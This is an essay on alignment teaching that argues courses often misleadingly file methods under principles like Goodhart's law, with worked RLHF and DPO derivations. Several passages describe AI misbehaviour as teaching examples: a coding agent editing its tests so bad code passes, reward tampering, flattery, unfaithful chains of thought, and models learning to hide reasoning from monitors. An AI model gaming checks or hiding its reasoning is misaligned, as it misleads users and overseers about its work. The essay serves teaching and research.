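# Misleading unification in AI alignment teaching: when methods do not fit the principles they illustrate

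## What it means to teach a method as an instance of a principle

AI alignment is the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Its techniques change quickly, so university courses, textbooks and online lessons often present a current method or failure as one case of a general principle. A typical example is the statement "reward hacking is Goodhart's law". Reward hacking means scoring well by a measure while failing the intention behind it, and Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

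Two real lessons make this link. *Reward Hacking*, a short online lesson, presents three examples as instances of Goodhart's law: a penalty on long replies that produces replies just under the limit with the useful part missing, a reward for politeness that produces grovelling, and a reward for passing tests that leads a coding agent to edit the tests. A longer lesson, *Reward Hacking and Goodhart's Law*, treats long-windedness, flattery, misleading written reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as "the same problem in different costumes". It concludes that every defence has to narrow the gap between measure and goal, weaken the optimization, or push it towards features that are harder to game.

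Suppose a student who has learned the sentence meets the agent that edits its tests. The student looks for a flaw in the measure and writes more tests, or cuts training short. But the tests may have been fine. Left alone, they would have failed the bad code, so the agent had something to gain by changing them. The problem was that the agent could write to the file, and a read-only test directory would stop it without improving the measure. Some versions of Goodhart's law are broad enough to cover this case, so the classroom sentence isn't plainly false, but the student has learned the wrong list of repairs from it. A different course would have suggested a different list. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, introduces reward hacking through King Midas, who words his wish badly and gets exactly what he asked for. A student of those notes would start by changing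 how the reward is specified.

### Principle, instance, departure and flag

A principle is a general claim or concept that a course uses to organize several methods or failures. An instance is a case that meets all of the principle's conditions. Newton's second law, F = ma, is a clear example from physics. *Approaches to Foster Transfer of Formal Principles* (Schalk, Saalbach and Stern, 2016) uses it to show how a formula states a relation between quantities and leaves out surface detail, while a concrete case applies that relation to a particular situation. Anyone can check such a case by measuring it with a scale and a stopwatch.

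Principles in AI alignment are rarely stated precisely. Goodhart's law has several wordings, and even the failures it is supposed to explain lack agreed definitions. Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), which announces a Harvard course, includes how to define reward hacking and unfaithfulness precisely among its open questions. So before a teacher can call a method an instance of a principle, someone has to write down the conditions it must meet.

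A departure is a condition or prediction of the principle that the example does not satisfy. *Lecture 9*, from a course on training language models, gives the usual prediction that when a system optimizes a stand-in for the real goal, performance on the real goal improves early in training and then gets worse. With an agent that edits its tests at the first opportunity, the early improvement may never happen, because the user has no working code at any point. That would be a departure even under a version of the law with no condition about who may write to the test file.

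A flag is a sentence, diagram or exercise that shows students where an example departs from the principle. It can be very short. *About This Course*, the introduction to a 2024 graduate alignment course, describes alignment as a match between an AI system's motivations and human values, but acknowledges that it is "a little ambiguous how good a match this concept is for LLMs" (large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots). A fuller flag would also name the condition in doubt. Students can't be expected to find it unaided because, as Schalk and colleagues point out, a learner who sees only one case can't know which of its details belong to the principle.

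### Three claims in one phrase

"X is an instance of Y" can mean that X meets Y's conditions. Long-windedness is a good candidate for an instance of Goodhart's law in this sense. According to *Reward Hacking and Goodhart's Law*, the people who label training data mildly prefer longer explanations, and the system that learns from their labels picks up "longer is better". The model under training then writes longer and longer answers, which raises its score but not their quality. This example has a measure, a goal that the measure roughly tracked, pressure on the measure, and a gap between measure and goal that opens under that pressure. An experiment could show that any of these is missing, which makes this the most useful of the three claims and the riskiest to assert.

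The same phrase can mean that people built X with Y as their aim. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method explained below, as a tool for integrating values into large models. It also says that the link between the score this method optimizes and the model's later performance "is not proven". These statements are compatible because the first is about the method's purpose and the second is about its results. But a lecturer who calls the learned score "human values" may mean only that it is intended to capture those values, while students take it to mean that it does.

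A method may also merely resemble the principle it is used to teach. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of course slides, describes a variant of RLHF in which a language model replaces the human raters. This is cheaper, but the ratings inherit that model's biases. In the proposal called amplification, models also help supervise a model, but the aim is to make the overseer more capable than the model it trains, usually by splitting a task among several assistants. Replacing a person with a model does not do that by itself. A resemblance can still be worth teaching if students know that it is an analogy.

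Five pairings of method and principle show how these claims get mixed up:

- Reward hacking, taught as Goodhart's law. One maxim then covers every way of earning a score against the developers' intention, whatever the cause.
- A reward model, taught as learned human values. A reward model is a network that predicts which of two outputs a labeller would prefer.
- AI feedback, taught as amplification. Here a model supplies the preference labels or critiques that a person would otherwise write.
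- The latents of a sparse autoencoder, taught as a network's true features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations (its internal numbers) from a few active units out of many. Each unit is a latent, and a feature is a property that the first network itself represents and uses.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring, taught as interpretability. A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer, and reading it can pass for reading the computation. The Harvard course announcement on Windows on Theory is more careful and puts the chain of thought between white-box methods, which look inside the network, and black-box ones.

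### Why courses lean on principles

Techniques go out of date fast. A lecturer who memorized the standard 2022 recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant would have had to rewrite the lecture several times since. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces how the recipe has changed. The 2022 version had three stages and began with roughly 10,000 example answers. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, began with about a million, added about a million preference pairs, and finished with a new kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct. DeepSeek R1 then made this kind of reinforcement learning a large-scale stage of its own. In January 2026, the technical report on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash described another step, in which developers train several specialist models and use them to teach a single final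 one. By July, Kimi K3's developers were doing this with nine specialists.

This reason appears in teaching materials. Hendrycks, in the 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, chose "time-tested, formal frameworks" from engineering, economics and other fields in the hope that they would help readers adapt as the risks change. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) has the rule "Design for transfer, not tools", because training on particular platforms soon loses its value. The course offers less support than this rule suggests, because it is built around the tasks of a literature review and deliberately avoids abstract AI principles. Its argument against teaching tools leaves open what to teach instead.

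Principles should also help students with cases that no teacher foresaw. National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) recounts an early experiment in which two groups of children threw darts at a target 12 inches under water. One group had heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that makes the target appear where it isn't. Both groups did equally well at 12 inches. When the experimenters moved the target to 4 inches, the children who knew about refraction did much better, because they could adjust. This is good evidence for teaching principles, but the new case was still a true instance of refraction, so the experiment did not test what happens when children apply a principle where it fails.

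That second situation can lead a student to choose the wrong procedure. According to *Promoting Complex Problem Solving by Introducing Schema-Governed Categories of Key Causal Models*, the way people classify a problem determines which procedures they use. Experts tend to classify by underlying principle, while people who classify by surface features may choose a procedure that cannot work. The student who filed the test-editing agent under "bad measure" was using a principle but still chose the wrong procedure.

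Another reason to teach a method as an instance of a principle, perhaps the best one, is that a principle with explicit assumptions, unlike a slogan, lets students find for themselves where real cases depart from it. The 2024 graduate course described in *About This Course* spends roughly half its time on idealized models of powerful AI, such as perfect planners, though its teacher concedes that real systems will differ from them in crucial ways. Students can make precise statements about an idealized model and then "poke at the assumptions" to see whether the conclusions still hold.

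Some teachers of fast-moving subjects would start with concrete problems instead of principles. *Designing a Hardware Reverse Engineering Course* (2026) draws on eight years of teaching people to work out how unfamiliar chips function, a subject with few textbooks or established course designs. It recommends building the course on problems from practice, because these are what is currently reliable, and introducing theory only where a task needs it. This advice is more about order than content, since students still learn the theory. Alignment students taught this way would see the edited test file before they heard of Goodhart's law.

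### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is normally a whole response, so the policy is the model being trained. A reward function assigns a number to an action. In Lambert's simplest example, a thermostat learns by trial and error to switch the heater on when the room is below 70°F, and the reward is a fixed part of the environment. Nobody can write down a reward function for "a helpful answer", so RLHF learns one from people's choices. The learned function is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants.

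The classic version is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text.
2. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts for this.
3. The model writes responses to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model gives each complete response one score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

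By the third step, the score is only an indirect measure of what people wanted. It predicts which answer a labeller would choose, and the labeller only compared answers with each other. The chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative shown, and both can be wrong.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as exp(r), the exponential of a score r, then r can be any number at all, which suits a neural network. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives

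P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where P is the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B, and r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses to the same prompt.

Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives a suitable pair of responses to a prompt asking for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Response A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while response B says it's "basically just physics". Suppose the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5 (invented numbers). The difference is 1.5, so the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82, that the labeller prefers A. The training loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller picked A, the loss is 0.20. If the labeller picked B, it is 1.70, and training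 pushes the two scores much harder, towards the opposite order. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, because only the difference enters the formula, so a score of 2.0 on its own doesn't show whether an answer is good. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which is a flag of the kind defined above.

The third step then maximizes this objective over policies π:

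E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

x is a prompt from the training set, y is the policy π's response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the average over prompts and responses. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model before this stage, and π(·|x) is the policy's probability distribution over responses to x. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far that distribution has moved from the reference. It is the sum, over all possible responses, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) weighted by π(y|x). The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

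If, for simplicity, the two answers about the sky are the only possible ones and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, its expected reward is 1.25. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 has an expected reward of 1.85 and a divergence of 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With β at 0.1, the new policy's objective is 1.81, which is better than the reference policy's 1.25. With β at 2, it is 1.11, which is worse.

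The penalty is large when the new policy puts substantial probability where the reference put little, as the discussion of regularization in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. If the reference gave an odd string of text one chance in a million and the new policy gave it one chance in two, the divergence would be about 6.2, some seventeen times the figure for the sensible change. This discourages the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, though a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty.

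In his opening lecture, Lambert called KL a distance, and a viewer objected. Lambert conceded in *Q&A 2* that it isn't one, because a distance must be the same in both directions and obey the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), and KL does neither. Swapping the two policies in the sky example changes the KL from 0.37 to 0.51. Post-training teams still use "KL distance" informally for how much a model has changed, which is harmless unless someone assumes KL is symmetric.

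## How courses and textbooks present these methods

The five pairings appear in syllabuses, textbooks and session plans, though seldom as bluntly as "reward hacking is Goodhart's law". The examples below are selected from public English-language materials, mostly from 2023 to 2026, that cover at least one of the pairings. They show how teachers word a claim and where they qualify it, but not what share of courses does so.

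A teacher who lists a paper under a unit heading claims much less about it than a textbook author who describes it in a sentence, because every reading has to go under some heading. Princeton University's *AI Safety & Alignment* (2025), the web page of an advanced seminar, lists a paper on measuring faithfulness (how well a chain of thought reports what caused the answer) under "Human Reward Design". The teacher presumably doesn't think that measuring faithfulness is a way to design rewards, but a student who has only the outline can't tell whether the heading is meant to describe the paper.

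### A corrected sentence about Goodhart's law

*AI Safety 101* is a text series that follows an online course from the training organisation BlueDot Impact. The newest sources in its chapter on reward misspecification date from September 2023. The chapter introduces Goodhart's law with a story about a Soviet nail factory, where planners rewarded the number of nails and got tiny, useless ones, then rewarded total weight and got lumps of steel. The chapter then applies the law to AI. In its wording, once a reward becomes an agent's objective, the agent will do everything it can to maximize the reward function instead of what its designers intended.

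A reader objected in the comments that this was "either ambiguous or not correct", and pointed to two essays, *Reward is not the optimization target* and *Models Don't "Get Reward"*. The objection is that training on reward strengthens some behaviours but does not necessarily give the policy anything like a desire for reward.

The chapter's example, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, shows the difference. The designers rewarded points as a stand-in for winning, and the boat learned to circle and collect them. An agent that sought points would presumably go elsewhere if the circle stopped yielding them, whereas a policy in which training had only strengthened the circling might continue. Both would earn the same score during training, so the designers can't tell from the score which one they have made. Some agents may well learn to seek reward, but that claim needs evidence, and the original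 sentence made it part of the meaning of Goodhart's law.

The chapter now uses the reader's proposed replacement word for word. When a proxy reward reinforces undesired behaviour, "the AI will learn to do things we don't want", and an AI that explores better is more likely to find behaviour that the reward model overrates. The author who replied already knew the distinction. An earlier draft had a whole subsection on it, but that had moved to the next chapter, away from the sentence it qualified, because it introduced the material there well.

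The chapter does not apply the correction consistently. The overview of its first section still lists a discussion of how a system's objectives differ from what it earns reward for, but the section does not contain one. Later, the chapter still describes most models as "designed as goal optimizers" and concludes that they are all vulnerable to Goodhart's law. *Specification*, an undated plan for a 90-minute discussion that seems to belong to the same series, tells participants to "think like a reward maximizer".

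Another comment on the chapter recommended *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper in which Gao and colleagues measured how true reward rises and then falls as a system optimizes a proxy. The chapter's source list doesn't include the paper, but the session plan quotes Gao and colleagues, who describe the effect in proxy objectives that come from "static learned models", such as reward models. But the plan's worked example for machine learning is again the boat race, where the proxy is the game's own score, which wasn't learned from data.

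### Reward tampering under several headings

*Specification Gaming*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), shares much of its text with *AI Safety 101*. CeSIA writes that solving reward misspecification would require metrics that resist "Goodhart's law-induced failures". It explicitly includes among these failures both the over-optimization of a proxy and reward tampering, in which an agent interferes directly with the reward signal.

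The same chapter provides grounds for an objection. CeSIA writes that reward hacking "does not always require reward misspecification", because a reward that describes the goal correctly can still have a buggy or corrupted implementation. In that case someone has to fix the code, because rewording the goal won't help. CeSIA also divides the reward process into a reward function, a mechanism that collects the data it needs, and a way for users to update it, and explains that an agent can interfere with various parts. A student who works through this can see where the coding agent that edits its own tests fits.

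Hendrycks's textbook, suggested reading for Fields Academy's graduate course *Mathematics for AI Safety*, uses a narrower term for the boat race. A caption that CeSIA reprints describes the boat as "exhibiting proxy gaming". Proxy gaming means exploiting a proxy, so nobody would apply the term to an agent that rewrites its reward.

Courses differ more visibly in their headings than in their texts. CeSIA treats tampering as part of reward misspecification, which it equates with outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right objective. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer curriculum of a student group at MIT, puts tampering under inner alignment, the problem of getting the trained system to take on the objective its designers gave it. The curriculum keeps reward hacking in the outer alignment week, where MAIA's *Outer Alignment* explains it as a gap between intended goals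 and the proxies used in training and doesn't mention Goodhart's law. Princeton's reading list includes a 2023 piece by Shah, who warns in its title that sorting failures into "outer" and "inner" is often confused.

An exercise can commit students to a principle more firmly than the text around it does. The *Specification* plan reasonably describes Goodhart's law as only "closely related" to reward hacking, but it then has participants fill in a table with examples of the law in machine learning. The table has columns for a terminal goal, a measurement and a "problem through misspecification", and below each example participants write how to improve the measurement. For the boat race, the plan suggests a reward for crossing the finish line and asks whether this would create new problems. The table has no place for a repair like the read-only test directory, which leaves the measurement unchanged.

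### Reward models and "human values"

Teachers mostly use the phrase "human values" to describe what a method is for. UMass' *AI Alignment* (2026) promises machine learning approaches that align agents "with human values and desires", which states an aim and doesn't describe what a reward model contains. *AI Safety 101* uses similar words for OpenAI's strategy and calls RLHF a crucial part of it. The chapter describes the training steps precisely: developers train the reward model "to predict what a human would rank higher". It also distinguishes narrow reward modelling, which learns a reward for a particular task, from attempts to find a person's "true human utility function".

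Other materials leave the matter open. The Princeton course covers how to align models reliably with human values, and a week later turns to the question "Whose values?" MAIA wants students to evaluate how RLHF and reward modelling "somewhat improve alignment while still leaving important gaps". The *Specification* plan has participants vote on statements, including that a reward function could capture a single person's values and that a perfect match with an individual's values would solve the alignment problem entirely.

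None of these teachers says outright that a trained reward model has learned human values, but a student could infer this from a course description that mentions values and a later unit on training a reward model.

### Where Constitutional AI goes

Anthropic published Constitutional AI in 2022. As *AI Safety 101* describes it, a model first uses a set of human-written principles (the constitution) to criticize and revise its own answers to harmful prompts, and is then trained on the revisions. Next it produces pairs of answers and uses the principles again to judge which answer in each pair is better. Developers combine these judgements about harmlessness with human preferences about helpfulness and train on the result. The chapter groups the method with RLHF under learning from feedback and says it scales better because it relies less on human supervision.

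BlueDot Impact covers Constitutional AI in its early 2024 introduction to scalable oversight, which describes methods meant to help people give accurate feedback on complex tasks. One method is iterated amplification, illustrated by a model that summarises pages, then uses those summaries to summarise chapters, and finally the whole book. Another is recursive reward modelling (RRM), in which AI assistants help people judge the outputs of newer AI systems. BlueDot calls Constitutional AI "a more concrete implementation of RRM" and explains that RRM can draw on amplification. A student who follows both links could connect AI feedback to amplification, although BlueDot never equates the two.

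BlueDot usefully notes, in the sentence after the comparison, that Constitutional AI "has AI replace the human role entirely" in producing feedback, whereas recursive reward modelling only assists people. In a footnote, BlueDot adds that it is "arguable" whether Constitutional AI counts as scalable oversight at all, that it is included to "help join the dots", and that the boundary is unimportant for the course. That may be right for a first overview. But the boundary matters a great deal to a student who later has to choose a method for work that people can't judge, and students can easily miss a footnote.

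BlueDot Impact is more reserved in its reading lists. Its course unit *Scalable oversight* lists the original amplification paper as a main resource and the Constitutional AI paper as optional. *Training safer models*, in a different course, puts the same introduction under "More safety techniques", a heading that suggests no principle.

The boldest wording comes from the teaching site of an alignment survey, preserved in a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Scalable Oversight*. The site proposes that "RLxF", its name for RLHF extended with AI components, is "a naive form of Scalable Oversight". It puts AI feedback under RLxF and gives amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate separate headings. Students can tell from the word "naive" that something is missing, but not what it is.

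The Princeton seminar covers amplification and Constitutional AI in the same week on scalable oversight, February 19, 2025, but puts them under different subheadings. The amplification paper is listed under "Scalable Oversight" and the Constitutional AI paper under "Specifying Values and Rules at Scale", which fits what a constitution does. MAIA separates the methods further, with Constitutional AI among the recommended readings on outer alignment and amplification among the further readings on oversight three weeks later.

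The *Specification* plan does include the strong claim, as another statement to vote on. The statement is that people will at some point be unable to judge complex scientific propositions and that reinforcement learning from AI feedback will be the solution. Students who argue about this have to ask why the AI giving the feedback would judge any better.

### Sparse autoencoders and their successors

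Courses quickly change which interpretability methods they teach. In spring 2026, the interpretability unit of MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* listed attribution graphs (maps of which internal parts contributed to an output) and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's activations). By summer the list also included natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words. MAIA's *Interpretability & Evals* now lists the best-known sparse-autoencoder papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, as further reading.

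MAIA writes that natural language autoencoders "can surface what models think but don't say". This claim is at least as strong as calling a latent a true feature, and it covers whole sentences. The week ends with Nanda's contrasting argument that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI, and students must give the best case on each side. But a method could be too unreliable to catch deception and still describe activations correctly, or it could fail at both, so the debate doesn't tell students whether the sentences an autoencoder produces match what is in the network.

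Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) raises that question more directly. Its session on putting activations into words has an optional reading titled *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* The sparse-autoencoder session on January 28 pairs a paper on extracting interpretable features with one titled *SAEs can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. A randomly initialized network has learned nothing, so the title alone should make a student wonder what an interpretable latent proves. Princeton's interpretability week includes the question of how to verify that such explanations are correct. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group, spends four weeks on what interpretability is for before starting on the methods in week 5.

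No syllabus in this selection states that latents are a network's true features, though the word "features" in the titles of the assigned papers may be enough to suggest it.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

MIT's students study chain-of-thought monitoring in week 5, under oversight rather than interpretability. MAIA's *Control & Scalable Oversight* calls it "a promising but fragile safety opportunity". In week 6, students see unfaithful chains of thought as an example of a finding from interpretability research. This order usefully teaches them that the chain of thought is one source of evidence, and that looking inside the network can show that it is misleading.

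Northeastern's outline lists its February 4, 2026 session on chain-of-thought reasoning under "Methods in interpretability", but the first assigned reading is *Chain of Thought is not Explainability*. Someone who read only the headings would get the course's position backwards. At the University of Chicago, the April 13, 2026 session comes right after sparse autoencoders. Its readings cover unfaithful explanations, the risk that training against a monitor teaches models to hide their reasoning, and how long monitoring will remain possible.

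A chapter can also classify a method carefully but describe it misleadingly. Grey and Segerie (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, another CeSIA textbook chapter, put chains of thought under process oversight, which means supervising how a system reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. This classification implies nothing about the network's internals. But their introduction describes such techniques as getting models to "think out loud", "making their reasoning processes transparent", which assumes that the text reports the reasoning.

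In their write-up of a Harvard class on how fast AI will spread through society, Chooi, Siwek and Wang report a debate over whether seeing the text a language model produces is itself a kind of interpretability. One argument in favour was that a chain of thought lets users check the reasoning behind an answer, which can be useful in informal settings.

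## Testing whether a method fits the principle

Whether reading a chain of thought is a kind of interpretability depends on what interpretability requires, so that has to be decided first. The same is true of the principles in the other four pairings, and an instructor can work out most of these requirements at a desk before writing the lesson.

### Six steps and four verdicts

1. State the principle with its conditions. Write it as a sentence that could turn out false, and list what has to hold for it to apply. If the principle has several wordings, choose one and keep to it.
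2. Match each part of the method to a part of the principle, in two columns. Leave a gap where a part has no counterpart.
3. Check each condition. Mark it as met, not met or unknown, and note the evidence.
4. Ask what the principle predicts and whether the method behaves that way. A prediction that would come true anyway is no use here.
5. Ask whether the principle recommends the right remedy. Think of a way the method fails, write down the repair that the principle suggests, and find out whether it works.
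6. Record the result as one of four verdicts.

The verdicts are:

- Full instance: the method meets every condition wherever people use it, and the predictions and remedies hold.
- Instance under stated conditions: this is true in some circumstances, which the instructor can name.
- Intended instance: developers built the method to satisfy the principle, but nobody has shown that it does.
- Analogy: the method shares some of the principle's structure but lacks at least one defining condition.

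A method that shares only vocabulary with the principle gets none of these and belongs under another heading.

A simple first case is whether a bicycle pump with a blocked outlet fits Boyle's law. Under the law, a gas's pressure multiplied by its volume stays constant as long as the amount of gas and its temperature don't change. The air in the barrel is the gas, and the plunger sets its volume. The blocked outlet keeps the amount of air fixed, but a fast stroke heats the air, so the temperature condition holds only for slow strokes. If the law applies, halving the volume should double the pressure. A slow stroke does this, but a stroke too fast for any heat to escape multiplies the pressure by about 2.6. Pulling the plunger back lowers the pressure, as expected from the law. After a fast stroke, letting the air cool also lowers the pressure, but that remedy doesn't follow from Boyle's law.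 The pump is therefore an instance of the law under stated conditions, namely a sealed outlet and a slow stroke.

### Explanation as unification

Teaching many methods under one principle resembles scientific explanation as Friedman (1974) describes it. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, he argued that science helps people understand the world by reducing the number of independent facts they must accept without explanation. His main example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as molecules obeying the laws of mechanics. From this one assumption, scientists can derive the relation between a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, how it diffuses, and how much heat it absorbs, so they accept one fact instead of three. Deriving only the first would have replaced one unexplained fact with another. The same laws of mechanics also cover planets and falling bodies.

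Friedman excluded a trivial way of making one statement cover several laws. Joining Boyle's law to the law of diffusion with an "and" gives a sentence from which both follow, but it explains neither, because people still need separate grounds for accepting each half. A unit heading such as "learning from feedback" may join methods in the same way. Counting independent laws is harder, and in *Explanation = unification?*, Roche and Sober repair one known fault in Friedman's theory and then raise a new criticism of it.

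Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification* (1981) also defended explanation as unification, and his developed theory counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is an argument with blanks, plus instructions for filling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example that organisms with two copies of the sickling gene variant develop sickle cell anaemia. Replacing the particulars with letters gives "organisms homozygous for A develop P", which still restricts what can fill the blanks. A looser version, "if X is O and A then X is P", fits almost any generalization. Kitcher wanted patterns that yield many conclusions and are stringent, meaning that they restrict what can fill the blanks. A course can easily make a principle cover more failures by loosening its wording until every new one fits, but this makes the principle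 less stringent. Fixing the wording at the start is meant to prevent this.

The main objection is that a pattern can fit many cases without giving their causes. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Explanation* lists quite different achievements that all count as unification. Linnaeus gave biologists a common scheme for classifying organisms. Lagrange's equations describe both a system of gravitating masses and an electric circuit, but nobody concludes that gravity and electricity have a common cause. Newton, by contrast, showed that one force moves the planets and makes objects fall. Only Newton's kind of unification clearly explains anything, if explaining means citing causes. Intelligence testing offers a statistical example. If ten tests all correlate with a single common factor, those ten correlations are enough to derive the 45 correlations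 between pairs of tests, but they don't explain why anyone scores well.

Morrison (2000) goes further and argues that unification and explanation often have little to do with each other. As Plutynski summarizes her position, general mathematical theories often leave out the machinery that shows how a process works. Unification still has defenders. Bangu (2016), in *Scientific explanation and understanding*, reports a consensus that the causal account has won and sets out to challenge it. An instructor doesn't have to take sides in this debate. The remedy needs a separate test because a student who has to repair a system needs to know what to change, and that depends on causes. The coding agent that edits its tests fits a loose pattern like "optimization exploits a flaw", but the pattern doesn't distinguish a bad test from a writable test file.

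### Shared relations and surface likeness

The two columns come from a cognitive science paper, Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which separated attributes of single objects, such as being yellow, from relations between objects, such as revolving around something. When people hear that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system, they infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. They also carry over only some relations. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but people infer only that the nucleus is more massive than the electron, because mass, attraction and orbit depend on one another and temperature is not part of that system. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations systematicity.

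An instructor can usefully contrast that analogy with the statement that the hydrogen atom is a central force system. A central force system is already abstract, just objects that attract and revolve, so it has no colour or temperature to discard. Gentner calls this comparison an abstraction, and a teacher who calls a method an instance of a principle is claiming something close to it. A sunflower, by contrast, looks like the sun but shares none of these relations with it. Two training methods whose descriptions both contain the word "reward" can likewise have only a surface resemblance.

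Gentner's categories describe how people interpret a comparison, but people can interpret one correctly and still believe something false. Someone can understand the comparison of an atom to the solar system, for example, and believe that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun, which physicists have known to be wrong since the 1920s. In a more recent overview, *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) stresses that inferences from an analogy are not guaranteed to be true. They have to be consistent with the mapping, must not contradict what people already know about the new case, and should be relevant to any goal the person has. So after filling in the columns, an instructor still has to check conditions and predictions. The columns make departures easier to find, because differences between corresponding parts tend to stand out once people have lined up two structures.

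### Direct preference optimization as RLHF

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a case where unification largely succeeds. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a way to train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Despite these differences, a lecturer has a mathematical argument for presenting DPO as RLHF.

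Take the principle to be that RLHF seeks the policy with the highest average reward, under a reward fitted to human comparisons, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For a given reward r, the policy that maximizes this is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses y. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and a small β makes that factor more extreme.

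To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for r:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Putting this expression for r into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π\*(·|x))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

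The two answers about the blue sky, which have scores of 2.0 and 0.5 and equal reference probabilities, illustrate this. With β at 2, Z is about 2.00 and the formula gives answer A a probability of 0.68. The objective is then 1.39, which is higher than the 1.25 for the reference policy and the 1.11 for the policy that chose A nine times in ten.

For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. Fortunately, the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

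r(x, y_A) − r(x, y_B) = β log(π\*(y_A|x)/π_ref(y_A|x)) − β log(π\*(y_B|x)/π_ref(y_B|x))

In the sky example the right-hand side is 0.61 − (−0.89), or 1.5, the original gap between the scores. Rafailov and colleagues then substitute the policy under training, π, for π\*. If y_w is the response a labeller preferred and y_l the one the labeller rejected, the loss for one comparison is

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

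where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the loss for training a reward model, with β times a log ratio in place of the reward model's score. Dropping Z(x) loses nothing, since Rafailov and colleagues show that shifting all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the optimal policy either.

Matching the parts gives a fairly full table:

| Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Human comparisons |
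| Reward model's score | β log(π/π_ref), computed from the policy itself |
| KL penalty on the policy's own responses | β and the reference policy, inside the loss |
| Responses that the policy writes during training, each with a score | No counterpart |

The algebra supports only the claim that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) presents the same formula for π\* as a model of how a decision maker chooses, where the penalty may describe a limited capacity to process information. The shared formula clearly doesn't imply that a model trained with RLHF has this limitation. Likewise, the shared optimum doesn't show that DPO and RLHF training reach it by the same route, or reach it at all.

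### Where DPO and RLHF come apart

The derivation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers and that the policy network can represent π\*. There also have to be enough comparisons, and they have to cover the responses that matter.

Coverage is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the sky prompt has a third possible response C, a string of nonsense, to which the reference policy gives a probability of 0.1, with 0.45 each for A and B. Labellers have compared only A with B, so the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A policy that writes C 1% of the time can have the same loss as one that writes it 90% of the time. In RLHF, the 90% policy would incur a KL penalty of about 3.5 with β at 2, more than twice the gap between the scores of A and B. The reward model could still overrate C, since it wasn't trained on C either, but the RLHF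 objective does at least depend on C's probability. In practice, a neural network's probabilities for different responses move together, so DPO won't necessarily produce nonsense, but its loss doesn't rule that out.

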